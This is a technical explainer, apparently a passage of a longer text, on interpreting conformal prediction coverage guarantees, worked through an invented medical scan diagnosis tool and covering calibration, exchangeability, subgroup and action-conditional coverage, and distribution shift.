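# Interpreting statistical coverage guarantees in safety-critical deployment

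## What a coverage guarantee says and how it is obtained

A predictive system with a coverage guarantee gives a prediction set instead of a single answer. The set is a list of labels if the task is to classify, or a range of values if the task is to estimate a number. Coverage is the rate at which these sets contain the correct answer, and the guarantee is that this rate is at least a given level, such as 90%, provided that certain assumptions hold. The best-known way to obtain such a guarantee is conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that can be applied to any trained model and need only a moderate number of extra labelled cases.

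These methods are useful in practice because a model's own confidence is hard to trust. A neural network that classifies images usually ends in a softmax layer, which gives each possible label a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers summing to 1. These numbers look like probabilities, but the calculation doesn't ensure that labels with a softmax value of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists too little data, biased data and choices of architecture among the things that can make such values unreliable. Conformal prediction uses the model's numbers only for ranking, and gets its coverage percentage by checking the model against labelled cases not used in training.

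The example used throughout is invented. A software tool reads a medical scan and lists possible diagnoses. Its developers calibrated it on 999 past cases from one hospital, each with a confirmed diagnosis, and set it to a target level of 90%. The target level is written 1 − α, where α is the permitted miss rate, here 0.1.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, in which developers split their data into one part for training and one for calibration. It has four steps.

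1. Train a model on one set of cases. Keep back n other labelled cases, the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output for a case. Compute it for every calibration case, using the correct answer.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
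4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer, and keep each answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

A simple score for the scan tool is 1 minus the softmax value of the diagnosis, so a diagnosis with a low softmax value gets a high score. With 999 calibration cases, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. If that score is 0.94, the tool lists every diagnosis with a softmax value of at least 0.06. It lists one diagnosis for an easy scan where the top value is 0.97, and three for a harder scan with values of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03.

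The same procedure works for numerical predictions. If a tool estimates the diameter of a tumour, the score can be the absolute difference between the estimate and the true diameter. The fourth step then keeps every diameter within the threshold q of the estimate, which gives the interval "estimate plus or minus q".

### Why the guarantee holds

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the proof in an appendix of about a page. It is worth following because every problem a coverage figure can have arises at one of the proof's steps.

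S₁ to S₉₉₉ are the scores of the calibration cases, and S₁₀₀₀ is the score of a new scan paired with its correct diagnosis. Nobody can compute S₁₀₀₀ when the scan arrives, because the correct diagnosis is still unknown, but the argument uses only its rank among the 1,000 scores.

By the fourth step, the correct diagnosis is on the list exactly when S₁₀₀₀ is no higher than the 900th smallest of the 999 calibration scores. Ignoring ties for now, this happens exactly when at most 899 calibration scores are lower than S₁₀₀₀. So the tool lists the correct diagnosis exactly when S₁₀₀₀ is among the 900 smallest of all 1,000 scores.

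Now suppose that the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that one could reorder them without changing their joint distribution. Then any of the 1,000 cases might just as well have been the new one, and S₁₀₀₀ is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it holds one of the best 900 ranks is 900/1,000, which is 90%. For general n and α the same steps give

P(the prediction set contains the correct answer) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α.

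Rounding up moves the threshold by less than one place, so coverage exceeds the target by less than 1/(n+1). When scores can tie, the lower bound still holds, but coverage may be higher. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that ties raise coverage by at most the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores.

The proof also shows why the third step uses n+1. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, because the new score has 21 possible ranks and 19/21 is just over 90%. The 18th smallest score would give only 18/21, or about 86%, even though 18 is 90% of 20. This correction matters a good deal when the calibration set is small, and below a certain size the method is no longer useful. With eight cases and a 90% target, the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest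 of eight scores, so by convention it is set to infinity and every possible answer is listed. Higher targets require more cases. For the scan tool, a 99.9% target requires at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the worst score in the calibration set. With the same 999 cases and a 99.99% target, the tool would have to list every diagnosis for every patient.

No step relied on a large sample or a particular data distribution, so statisticians call the result finite-sample and distribution-free. The probability in the formula is an average over all the new cases that might arrive and all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. This is called marginal coverage. Coverage may be above or below 90% for a particular group of patients, or for the tool as calibrated on its one actual set of 999 cases.

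### Exchangeability and independent sampling

The argument depends entirely on exchangeability. Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to m, (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₘ). If the scan tool's cases are exchangeable, a statistician who received all 1,000 scans with their correct diagnoses, but was not told how they were ordered, could do no better than chance at guessing which scan was the new one.

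The more familiar assumption in statistics and machine learning is that cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.). I.i.d. cases are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases can depend on one another, even though each has the same distribution.

Drawing without replacement is the standard example of data that are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose a hospital archive holds 5,000 scans, 600 of which show a tumour, and someone draws 1,000 at random. Each tumour scan drawn leaves fewer in the archive, so the draws are dependent, but every order of the same 1,000 scans is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a starker example with two quantities that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The chance that the second quantity is 1 is 1/4 if the first is 1 and 3/4 if the first is 0.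 The two quantities are therefore dependent, but swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they are exchangeable.

Dependence can also come from a shared unknown. If a hospital tosses a coin to decide which of two scanners will take all 1,000 images, the images are dependent through the choice of scanner but still exchangeable, because their order carries no information. If the hospital replaces the scanner after the 999th image, the images are no longer exchangeable. Such changes are common in clinical practice. Exchangeability, though weaker than independence, is enough for marginal coverage. Some stronger results, including those on the coverage achieved with a single fixed calibration set, assume independent sampling.

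Only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable. The training data may come from a different distribution, as Hullman and colleagues point out, so the developers of the scan tool could have trained their model on another country's patients. But they had to calibrate it on cases not used for training. Tibshirani (2022) explains why in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, using a model that predicts a number. A fitted model tends to be more accurate on the cases it was fitted to than on new ones. If those cases are also used for calibration, the errors are too small, which makes the threshold too small, and the resulting intervals generally contain the true value less often than the target rate.

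People who keep the two sets apart can still make a subtler version of the error. Suppose a vendor tries two versions of the scan model on the 999 calibration cases, keeps the one with fewer errors and then computes its threshold from those same cases. The guarantee no longer applies, even to exchangeable data, because the calibration cases helped to choose the model and the new case did not. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes an exercise on this point. The shortfall in coverage is probably small with two versions and 999 cases, but it might not be with hundreds of versions, and the theorem does not limit it in either case. The remedy is to choose the model on one set of cases and calibrate on another.

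### What a poor model changes

The rank argument uses the model only through its scores, so it holds for any scoring rule fixed before calibration, even if the model is poor. This makes the method very attractive to anyone who has to use a system whose inner workings are hard to analyze. It also means that a coverage figure is not evidence of the model's quality.

A tool can satisfy the guarantee and still be useless. Suppose the scan tool chooses among twenty diagnoses, and we replace its model with a random number generator that gives each diagnosis a score between 0 and 1. The threshold, which is the 900th smallest of 999 such scores, will be close to 0.9. Each diagnosis, right or wrong, then has a 90% chance of scoring below the threshold. The tool lists eighteen diagnoses per patient on average, and the list includes the correct one 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that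 when the scores are noise, the sets are random samples of the possible labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

Less extreme differences between models also affect the size of the sets. Tibshirani presents simulations, first published with Lei and others in 2018, that compared five algorithms, from the lasso (a form of linear regression) to random forests, on 200 cases with 2,000 features each. The simulations used three kinds of data, two of which violated the usual textbook assumptions about errors. Coverage was almost exactly 90% for every algorithm and at every setting of its tuning parameters. The average length of the intervals varied widely, and it rose and fell with the algorithm's prediction error. He explains this by saying that a bad algorithm's interval includes values that are unlikely to occur, which makes it longer without reducing coverage.

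The choice of score also matters, even when the model is fixed. In another example from the same slides, constant-width intervals covered 89.7% of cases with an average length of 1.247. Dividing each error by an estimate of the noise at that point gave 89.9% coverage with an average length of 1.105, about 11% shorter. For classification, one alternative to the simple softmax score is the sum of the softmax values from the most likely label down to the label in question.

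A buyer who is told only "90% coverage" cannot tell a precise diagnostic tool from a random number generator. The typical length of the list of diagnoses would distinguish them. Long lists reflect errors in the model, a badly chosen score, or difficult cases. They are not a sign of excess caution in the calibration step, because without ties in the scores, coverage can exceed its target only slightly.

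### Origins and related guarantees

Conformal prediction grew out of work in the 1990s by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik at Royal Holloway, University of London. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), a 1998 conference paper later put online, describes the earliest form. The method used support-vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on only a few training examples, called support vectors. To classify a new image, it fitted the machine twice, once with each possible label. If the wrong label turned the image into one of the few support vectors, that was a coincidence whose probability one could calculate. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik called this probability the "incertitude" of the prediction and explained that a prediction with an incertitude of 5% fails about as often as a £1 ticket wins £20 in a fair lottery.

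Gammerman and colleagues tested their new algorithm on telling handwritten 2s from 7s in American postal data, with 800 images for training and 100 for testing. It made five errors and an ordinary support-vector machine made one, so they kept the support-vector machine's predictions and attached their own measure of confidence to them. Conformal prediction has worked this way ever since, with an existing model making the predictions and a separate method measuring confidence in them. The paper assumed that the data were drawn independently from a single distribution, though its proof already worked by comparing the data with their own permutations.

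Refitting a model for every candidate answer takes a lot of computation and is infeasible with a large neural network. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, which fits the model only once but requires holding back part of the data. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. That book, by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, appeared in 2005 and remains the standard reference on the theory.

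Three related methods give guarantees about something other than a plain miss:

- Conformal risk control keeps the average of a chosen loss below a set level, for losses that can only fall as the prediction set grows, such as the share of a scan's tumours that the tool leaves out.
- Risk-controlling prediction sets handle losses of the same kind, but keep the average loss over new cases below the level with a stated probability, such as 95%, over the draw of the calibration set.
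- Learn-then-test uses hypothesis tests to find settings that meet such a limit with a stated probability, and it works even when the loss does not fall steadily, as with the error rate of a tool that answers only when it is confident.

### Four questions for the reader of a coverage figure

Interpreting the scan tool's 90% figure requires knowing what it averages over, what it assumes, which event it describes, and how far that assumption can be trusted. The figure is an average over patients and calibration sets, whereas a doctor has one patient at a time and a tool with one calibration set. It assumes that the new score is exchangeable with 999 scores collected in the past from a single hospital. The event is that the correct diagnosis appears somewhere on a list, and a patient can still come to harm when it does. The theorem is proven, but whether its assumption holds at a given clinic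 this year is an empirical question, and the 90% does not account for the chance that it is false.

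## Which cases the percentage averages over

Suppose every assumption holds for the scan tool: its developers drew the 999 calibration cases independently from the same population as its current patients, nothing has changed since, and no two scores are equal. The 90% figure is then correct as an average, but it does not determine how often the tool misses with its one calibration set, how the misses are distributed among patients, or how often a list is right when a doctor would act on it.

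### The luck of the calibration draw

The threshold is one of the calibration scores, so a different draw of 999 cases would have given a different threshold and coverage. Once the developers fix the threshold, the tool has a definite coverage over new patients, called its calibration-conditional coverage. If the cases are sampled independently, one can calculate exactly how this coverage varies from draw to draw.

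Let F(s) be the share of new cases whose correct answer scores at most s. A tool with threshold s then has coverage F(s). If the scores are continuous, applying F to a calibration score gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data. The threshold is the kth smallest of n scores, so the coverage is the kth smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has a standard distribution:

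coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

The mean of this distribution is k/(n+1), which is the marginal coverage. Its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1−α)/n), so halving the spread takes four times as many cases.

With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 10 and the threshold is the largest score. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 999 cases, coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution and lies between about 88% and 92% in 95% of draws.

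| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage that 95% of draws reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 20% | 74% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 11% | 83% |
| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 999 | 900th | 90.0% | under 0.001% | 88% |

The same spread appears with real medical images. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, trained a classifier on 10,000 images from a public collection of stained colon tissue to distinguish nine tissue types. They divided part of the remaining images into many calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200, and used the rest to measure the coverage from each set. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires, but 19% of the sets of ten gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% in the table. This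 shortfall disappeared only with sets of 200.

The averaged guarantee applies even to a hospital that calibrates only once. Before the calibration cases are drawn, there is a 90% chance that the list for any given future patient will contain the correct diagnosis. Kladny and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that the guarantee presumes a hospital that recalibrates with fresh cases before each round of use, whereas real hospitals calibrate once or rarely. But the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate over the thousands of patients who follow a single calibration, because they all share one threshold and an unlucky draw affects them all.

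Vladimir Vovk proved a guarantee for this situation in 2012. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, restate it. For independent draws and any error level E that the developers choose beforehand,

P(coverage given the calibration set ≥ 1 − E) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ = P(Bin(n, E) ≤ ⌊α(n+1)⌋ − 1).

Here Bin(n, E) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability E. For continuous scores this is the Beta distribution in another form, since coverage falls below 1 − E exactly when at most n − k calibration scores land in the worst share E of the score distribution. The developers of the scan tool can therefore claim coverage of at least 88% with 95% confidence. To claim 90% with the same confidence, they only need to use the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 900th,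 which makes the lists slightly longer. Kladny and colleagues consider guarantees of this kind informative only for very large calibration sets. According to the table, 200 cases already support a claim of 86%, though whether that counts as a large set depends on how rare the disease is.

The formula looks like the one for binomial confidence intervals, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934, which turns a count of failures in n trials into a range for the underlying failure rate. Coppola and Mazo warn against confusing the two and name three papers from 2024 that did so while certifying the safety of automatic control systems. Their counterexample has two trial runs, each scored 1 if the system enters an unsafe state and 0 if it doesn't. At a suitable setting, the prediction set for the next run is "safe" unless both trial runs failed, in which case it is "safe or unsafe".

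Suppose a system fails in 95% of its runs. About 90% of the time, both trial runs fail, and the set then has 100% coverage because it rules nothing out. Otherwise the set is "safe" and has 5% coverage. Vovk's theorem gives 81% confidence that coverage is at least 10%, which is true because the set rules nothing out often enough. But if an engineer sees one safe run and one failure, obtains the set "safe", and concludes with 81% confidence that the system fails at most 90% of the time, she is wrong, as is everyone else who draws this conclusion about this system.

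Coppola and Mazo recommend the classical interval for estimating a failure rate. For the scan tool, this means keeping its threshold fixed, running it on new labelled cases and counting the misses. If it misses 100 of 1,000, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 8% to 12%. This interval applies to the specific tool the hospital has, calibrated on one particular set of cases.

### How the misses can fall on one group

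Average coverage of 90% over all patients is only a weak guarantee for any one group. All of the misses may fall in the same group, so a group that makes up a share g of patients can have a miss rate as high as α/g, where α is the overall miss rate (here 10%). Coverage might be as low as 80% in a group that makes up half of all patients, 50% in one that makes up a fifth, and zero in one that makes up a tenth or less.

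Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* with a doctor who gives each patient a range, with 95% coverage, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is far enough above 95% to bring the average up to 95%. Barber and colleagues remark that a patient is not comforted by knowing that someone else's very accurate prediction balances out their own inaccurate one.

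Misses in practice also follow a pattern. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, examined classifiers on large photo datasets. They sorted the test images by the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax value, and by how far down its ranking the correct label stood. Among images that the classifier got wrong, coverage fell as its confidence rose, even though they had first rescaled the softmax values to better match the classifier's accuracy.

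This can happen with the scan tool, which lists each diagnosis with a softmax value of at least 0.06. If the model gives 0.97 to a wrong diagnosis, only 0.03 is left for all the others, so the doctor sees only the wrong one. The list is shortest and looks most certain when the model is most confident in a wrong diagnosis.

A score that sums softmax values can help but doesn't remove the problem. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple softmax score gives the shortest lists on average but tends to cover too few hard cases and too many easy ones. Summing the values is meant to correct this, but Kaur and colleagues found their pattern with scores of that type.

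### Why no method can promise 90% for every patient

A patient would like 90% coverage given everything in their own scan and records. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. In Barber and colleagues' version, if a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every feature value x, for every possible distribution of the data, then its prediction interval has infinite expected length at almost every x, except at values that individually have positive probability.

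Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for patients with any given features, whatever the population. A patient with a detailed enough record has no exact match in the calibration set. A region around that patient's features x can be so small that 999 calibration cases will almost certainly include nobody from it. Suppose a second population is identical to the real one, except that everyone inside the region has the outcome y, where y is any number. Data from the two populations look the same, so the method behaves the same way in both. In the second population, the interval must include y at least 90% of the time for patients in the region, because the guarantee has to hold there too. It must then include y about as often in the real population, even if y is absurd. This applies to every y, so the interval contains each possible number with a probability of about 90%, and its expected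 length is infinite.

The same reasoning applies to lists. With twenty possible diagnoses, each would have to appear about 90% of the time, so the lists would be no better than the random number generator's.

If we assume that patients with similar features have similar outcomes, calibration cases near x provide information about x, and coverage for each patient can approach 90% as the data grow. But the original guarantee did not need this assumption about the distribution, and for a calibration set of fixed size the result is only approximate.

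In some tasks, the goal of 90% coverage for a single case is hard to interpret. Kaur and colleagues point out that in image classification, the image often fully determines the correct label. If a scan leaves no doubt about the diagnosis to a qualified reader, the list that a calibrated tool gives for that scan either contains the diagnosis or doesn't. The 90% describes a collection of scans, so interpreting it requires knowing which scans are included.

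Barber and colleagues also considered a more modest goal, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to set the overall miss rate at αδ instead of α. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, its miss rate is then at most αδ/δ = α. Guaranteeing 95% coverage in every tenth of the population this way requires 99.5% coverage overall, and the intervals would usually be very wide. Their main theorem is that no method valid for all distributions can do substantially better. The groups include ones that no doctor would name, such as one made up of scattered small regions where the tool happens to fail.

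### Coverage by group or by label

Developers can guarantee coverage for each group if the groups are defined beforehand. They divide the calibration cases by group, compute a threshold for each, and use the threshold for the new patient's group. The rank argument then applies within each group. Kaur and colleagues trace this method, known as Mondrian conformal prediction, to work by Vovk and others in 2003. It gives exact guarantees for groups that do not overlap, such as age bands.

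Guaranteeing 90% coverage in each group requires at least nine calibration cases from each group. If a group has only slightly more than that, its coverage can still be well below 90%, depending on which cases were sampled. Suppose that 40 of the 999 calibration patients are under 25. Their threshold is the 37th smallest of 40 scores, and there is a 13% chance that the tool's coverage for patients under 25 is below 85%. If the developers instead divide their cases into twenty groups of about 50, they should expect about two of the groups to have coverage below 85%, although the averaged guarantee holds for all twenty. A claim of 90% coverage "in every subgroup" therefore means little without the number of calibration cases in the smallest subgroup.

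Groups often overlap, since a patient can be under 25, female and scanned on an old machine. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the patient and use the largest. This is safe, but Kaur and colleagues note that it can give very wide intervals, and they point to a later method by Gibbs and others (2023) with exact guarantees for overlapping groups.

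How many groups one can protect this way depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. Barber and colleagues show that their intervals are close to the best of their type if the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log n, where n is the number of calibration cases. They also show that if the collection is very rich relative to the amount of data, the crude method of setting a stricter overall target is again essentially the best available.

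Coverage by label instead groups cases by their correct answer. It might guarantee that among patients who have a tumour, the list includes "tumour" at least 90% of the time. Nobody knows a new patient's true label, so the tool tests each candidate diagnosis against its own threshold, computed from past patients who had that diagnosis. This guarantee is close to one of sensitivity in the medical sense, and it is often what matters most when one kind of miss is much worse than another.

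Setting a separate threshold for each disease is difficult when some diseases are rare, because there are few cases to calibrate on. A disease that affects 1% of patients supplies about ten of the 999 calibration cases. The threshold for that disease is the worst of those ten scores, and there is a 20% chance of coverage below 85%. If one of the ten cases was very unusual, the threshold will also be so lenient that the disease appears on the lists of many patients who don't have it. Ding and others (2023) try to reduce the data needed by calibrating clusters of labels together.

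For anything finer than named groups, developers can only try to get closer to equal coverage. Some methods improve the score, for example by dividing each error by an estimate of how hard the case is. Others adjust the threshold, giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, bound the gap between the target and the coverage for a given kind of case by three terms:

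- Score-estimation error comes from having learned the score on limited data.
- Calibration error comes from computing the threshold on a limited number of cases.
- Conditional mismatch arises when scores for this kind of case are distributed differently from the scores that set the threshold.

Larger samples reduce the first two. Conditional mismatch can remain however much data the developers collect, if they use one threshold for cases whose scores are distributed differently. For example, a vendor who calibrates on more adults has not addressed a complaint about poor coverage in children.

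### Finding the patients with low coverage

No guarantee holds for every kind of patient, so analysts have to check where coverage falls short. They usually divide a labelled test set into groups and compare coverage across them. This works for groups they thought to check, provided the groups are large enough. Otherwise, they use an algorithm to cluster similar cases, or search for the "slab" (a slice of the feature space between two parallel boundaries) with the lowest coverage.

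In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) test whether coverage varies between kinds of case. They mark each test case as a hit or a miss and train a second model to predict the hits from the features. If coverage is 90% for every kind of case, no such model can do better than always answering "90%", so if one does better on cases it was not trained on, coverage must vary with the features. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage. With a suitable way of scoring the predictions, it estimates the average absolute gap between the target and the coverage for each kind of case.

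A comparison of the new measure with older ones used artificial data with eight features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes. One set of intervals had constant width, so it covered some regions too often and others too rarely, with an average gap of 0.098 from the 90% target. The other set had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. With 1,500 test cases, the new measure gave 0.091 for the constant-width intervals and −0.005 for the perfect ones. The average gap across clusters barely distinguished the two sets, at 0.016 and 0.014 respectively. Coverage in the worst slab was 74% for the constant-width intervals and 79% for the perfect ones, wrongly suggesting that the perfect intervals had a coverage problem. The slab search still gave misleading values with 50,000 test cases.

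This is good evidence that a reassuring table of coverage by cluster can be worthless. The new method also has limits. It gives only a lower bound in expectation, because a weak second model won't find differences that a stronger one would. It also averages over patients, so if the tool misses every patient in a group that makes up 1% of the population, the average gap rises by less than 0.02, which a modest test set could easily fail to detect. For a small group that matters, there is no substitute for collecting labelled cases from it and counting how many the tool misses.

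### The outputs that people act on

Doctors group patients by the tool's output as well as by facts about the patients. A doctor tends to act when the tool lists one diagnosis and order more tests when it lists five. Coverage can differ sharply between these groups.

Suppose a simpler tool has only two labels, "healthy" and "ill", and 120 of 1,000 patients are ill. The tool gives 500 patients the single label "healthy", and it is wrong about 100 of them. The other 500 receive both labels.

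| List shown | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Lists with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Healthy" | 100 | 400 | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| "Healthy" and "ill" | 20 | 480 | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| All lists | 120 | 880 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Coverage is exactly the targeted 90%, but the list includes the correct label for all of the healthy patients and only 20 of the 120 ill ones (17%). Lists with a single label, the only ones that give the doctor any information, are right 80% of the time. Lists with both labels raise the average because they always include the correct one.

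A model has to be quite bad to produce this table, because the patients it labels healthy are five times as likely to be ill as those it leaves undecided. But the coverage guarantee holds for bad models as well as good ones, and the confident errors that Kaur and colleagues found are of this type. In general, if a share g of patients receives the kind of output people act on, the error rate among those outputs can be as high as α/g.

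Calibrating by label would fix only part of this, because a coverage guarantee for ill patients does not limit the error rate among patients the tool calls healthy. At 90% coverage for ill patients, the tool would miss 12 of the 120 on average. Those 12 misses would make the single label "healthy" wrong 3% of the time if 400 patients still received it, but 60% of the time if only 20 did.

One response is selection-conditional coverage, which holds for the cases that a stated rule picks out, such as all those with short lists. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, go further and ask for coverage within every group that a decision creates. They assume a fixed list of actions and a table that gives the value of each action for each true diagnosis. The decision-maker looks up the worst result that each action could have,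 given the diagnoses on the list, and takes the action whose worst result is best. The guarantee is then

P(the prediction set contains the correct answer | the rule selects action a) ≥ 1 − α, for every action a.

Separate thresholds for groups defined in advance will not achieve this, because the groups depend on the thresholds. A more lenient threshold lengthens the lists, which changes the actions the rule selects and moves patients between groups. Zhu and colleagues therefore fit the thresholds for all actions together. For each possible diagnosis of a new patient, they add the patient to the calibration cases as if that diagnosis were correct, refit the thresholds, and keep the diagnosis if it passes. The guarantee requires only exchangeability, but it is again an average over calibration sets.

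If the two-label tool had met a 90% guarantee of this kind, with "send home" as the action for a single "healthy", then on average at most 50 of 500 patients sent home would have been ill, instead of 100. For rare actions, coverage can be well above the target. With independent cases and continuous scores, coverage for action a exceeds its target by at most |A|/((n+1) × P(a)), where |A| is the number of actions, n is the number of calibration cases and P(a) is how often the rule selects a. For four actions, 999 calibration cases and an action that 3% of patients receive, the bound is 13 percentage points. At a 90% target, this allows 100% coverage, so the tool could list every diagnosis for all of those patients.

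Zhu and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity), four actions and a 95% target. It was the only method they tested that reached the target for each action, and it made fewer errors they classed as critical. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never did.

The average list, however, contained 3.37 of the four possible diagnoses, against 3.25 for the best-known earlier method. Zhu and colleagues reasonably present the small difference as a sign that their stronger guarantee is not simply the result of longer lists. But with either method, the lists rule out, on average, fewer than one of the four diagnoses. The experiment shows that coverage for each action is attainable, but leaves doubt about how much such lists would help a doctor.

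The guarantee also covers only the groups that the rule itself creates. A doctor who follows the tool's advice for some patients and overrules it for others creates a different group. If she sends home only the patients who seem well to her, the error rate among them may be above or below 10%, and the calibration does not limit it.

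## How deployment breaks the exchangeability assumption

The scan tool's 999 calibration scores came from one process. Patients arrived at one hospital, a technician scanned them, a model with certain settings turned each scan into softmax values, and someone later confirmed the diagnosis. The guarantee extends to a new patient if the same process produces that patient's score. The calibration scores contain no information about the clinic where the tool will run, so someone has to check this by comparing how the scores were produced with how the clinic will use the tool.

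### Comparing the deployment with the calibration

A developer or buyer can start by listing everything that helped produce the calibration scores. Beside each item, they can write its counterpart in deployment and mark it as the same, different or unknown. An unknown should count as a difference until someone finds out. Six items cover most situations.

| Source of the calibration scores | What to ask about the deployment | A possible difference for the scan tool |
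|---|---|---|
| Cases | Who are the patients, and how do they reach the tool? | A screening clinic, where most people are healthy |
| Labels | Who decides what the correct answer is, and by what test? | A radiologist's opinion instead of a biopsy |
| Model | Is it exactly the same trained model? | The vendor retrained it in the spring |
| Settings | Will it run with the same numerical precision, temperature and image resolution? | A cheaper computer requires lower precision |
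| Context | What does the model receive besides the case? | The clinic's software adds the referral letter |
| Users | Who chooses and prepares the cases? | Doctors consult the tool only when they are unsure |

All 999 calibration patients had a confirmed diagnosis. The calibration set therefore leaves out patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed, perhaps because the scan looked harmless or because they moved away, but the tool will be used on patients like them. This gap is easy to overlook because the tool doesn't need diagnosis labels once it is in use.

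Any difference between calibration and deployment that affects the scores removes the basis for the guarantee. Whether coverage then falls, rises or stays the same depends on how the scores shift relative to the threshold. A difference can change which patients and diagnoses the tool is used for, or the score it gives to the same patient.

### Changes in the cases

Coverage can fall when a tool is used on a different mix of patients from the one it was calibrated on. Suppose that 80% of the calibration hospital's scans are easy and 20% are hard, and that the tool covers 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At a specialist clinic where 60% of scans are hard, it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The tool treats each scan as before, and only the mix has changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of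 inputs changes but the probability of each diagnosis for a given scan does not. Coverage falls here because the tool covers hard scans less often than easy ones. If it covered 90% of both, overall coverage would be 90% at either site.

In **label shift**, diagnoses become more or less common, but each disease looks the same on a scan as before. The two-label tool from the previous section covered every healthy patient but only one ill patient in six. With 12% of patients ill, its overall coverage was 90%. If 30% are ill, coverage drops to 75%. If 5% are ill, it rises to about 96%, though the tool still misses five out of six ill patients. Separate thresholds for each label protect against this kind of change, because coverage among ill patients doesn't depend on how many there are, but they don't protect against a change in how the disease looks.

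**Drift over time.** Scanners age, treatments change and new variants of a disease appear. If coverage starts at 90% and falls by half a percentage point a month, it is 84% after a year. An audit that pools the whole year's cases would report about 87%, which overstates coverage for current patients. Drift can also affect the calibration set. If the developers collected their 999 cases over ten years, the oldest may be a poor guide to today's patients.

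**Repeated cases from one source.** Suppose the 999 scans came from only 37 patients, with 27 scans each, and that all scans of one patient get nearly the same score. The 900th smallest score then belongs to the patient with the 34th smallest score out of 37. A new patient's score is equally likely to take any of 38 ranks, so average coverage is 34/38, or 89.5%, only slightly below 90%. But coverage now varies with the calibration draw as much as it would with 37 cases. There is a 17% chance that the tool's coverage is below 85%, compared with less than 0.001% for 999 independent cases. It is therefore more useful to ask how many patients were in the calibration set than how many scans.

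The same reasoning applies to hospitals. All 999 scans came from one hospital, so they are a sample of one for predicting coverage at other hospitals, and adding more scans from the same hospital would not change that. A vendor who took one random scan from each of nine randomly chosen hospitals could promise 90% marginal coverage for a random scan from a tenth hospital chosen the same way, because the rank argument would apply to the ten scans.

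**Feedback from the tool's actions.** A tool can also change the mix of cases it later receives. Suppose it handles easy scans so well that family doctors learn to recognize them and stop referring half of those patients. Where there were once 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones, there are now 400 easy and 200 hard, and coverage falls from 90% to 87%. The tool's influence caused the entire change, and no test before launch could have detected the problem.

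Feedback can corrupt the labels too. If patients whose list shows only "healthy" go home without a follow-up, nobody records which of them were ill. A later calibration set drawn from confirmed cases will leave out the tool's most serious misses, so the new threshold will appear to give higher coverage than it does.

### Changes in the scores for the same cases

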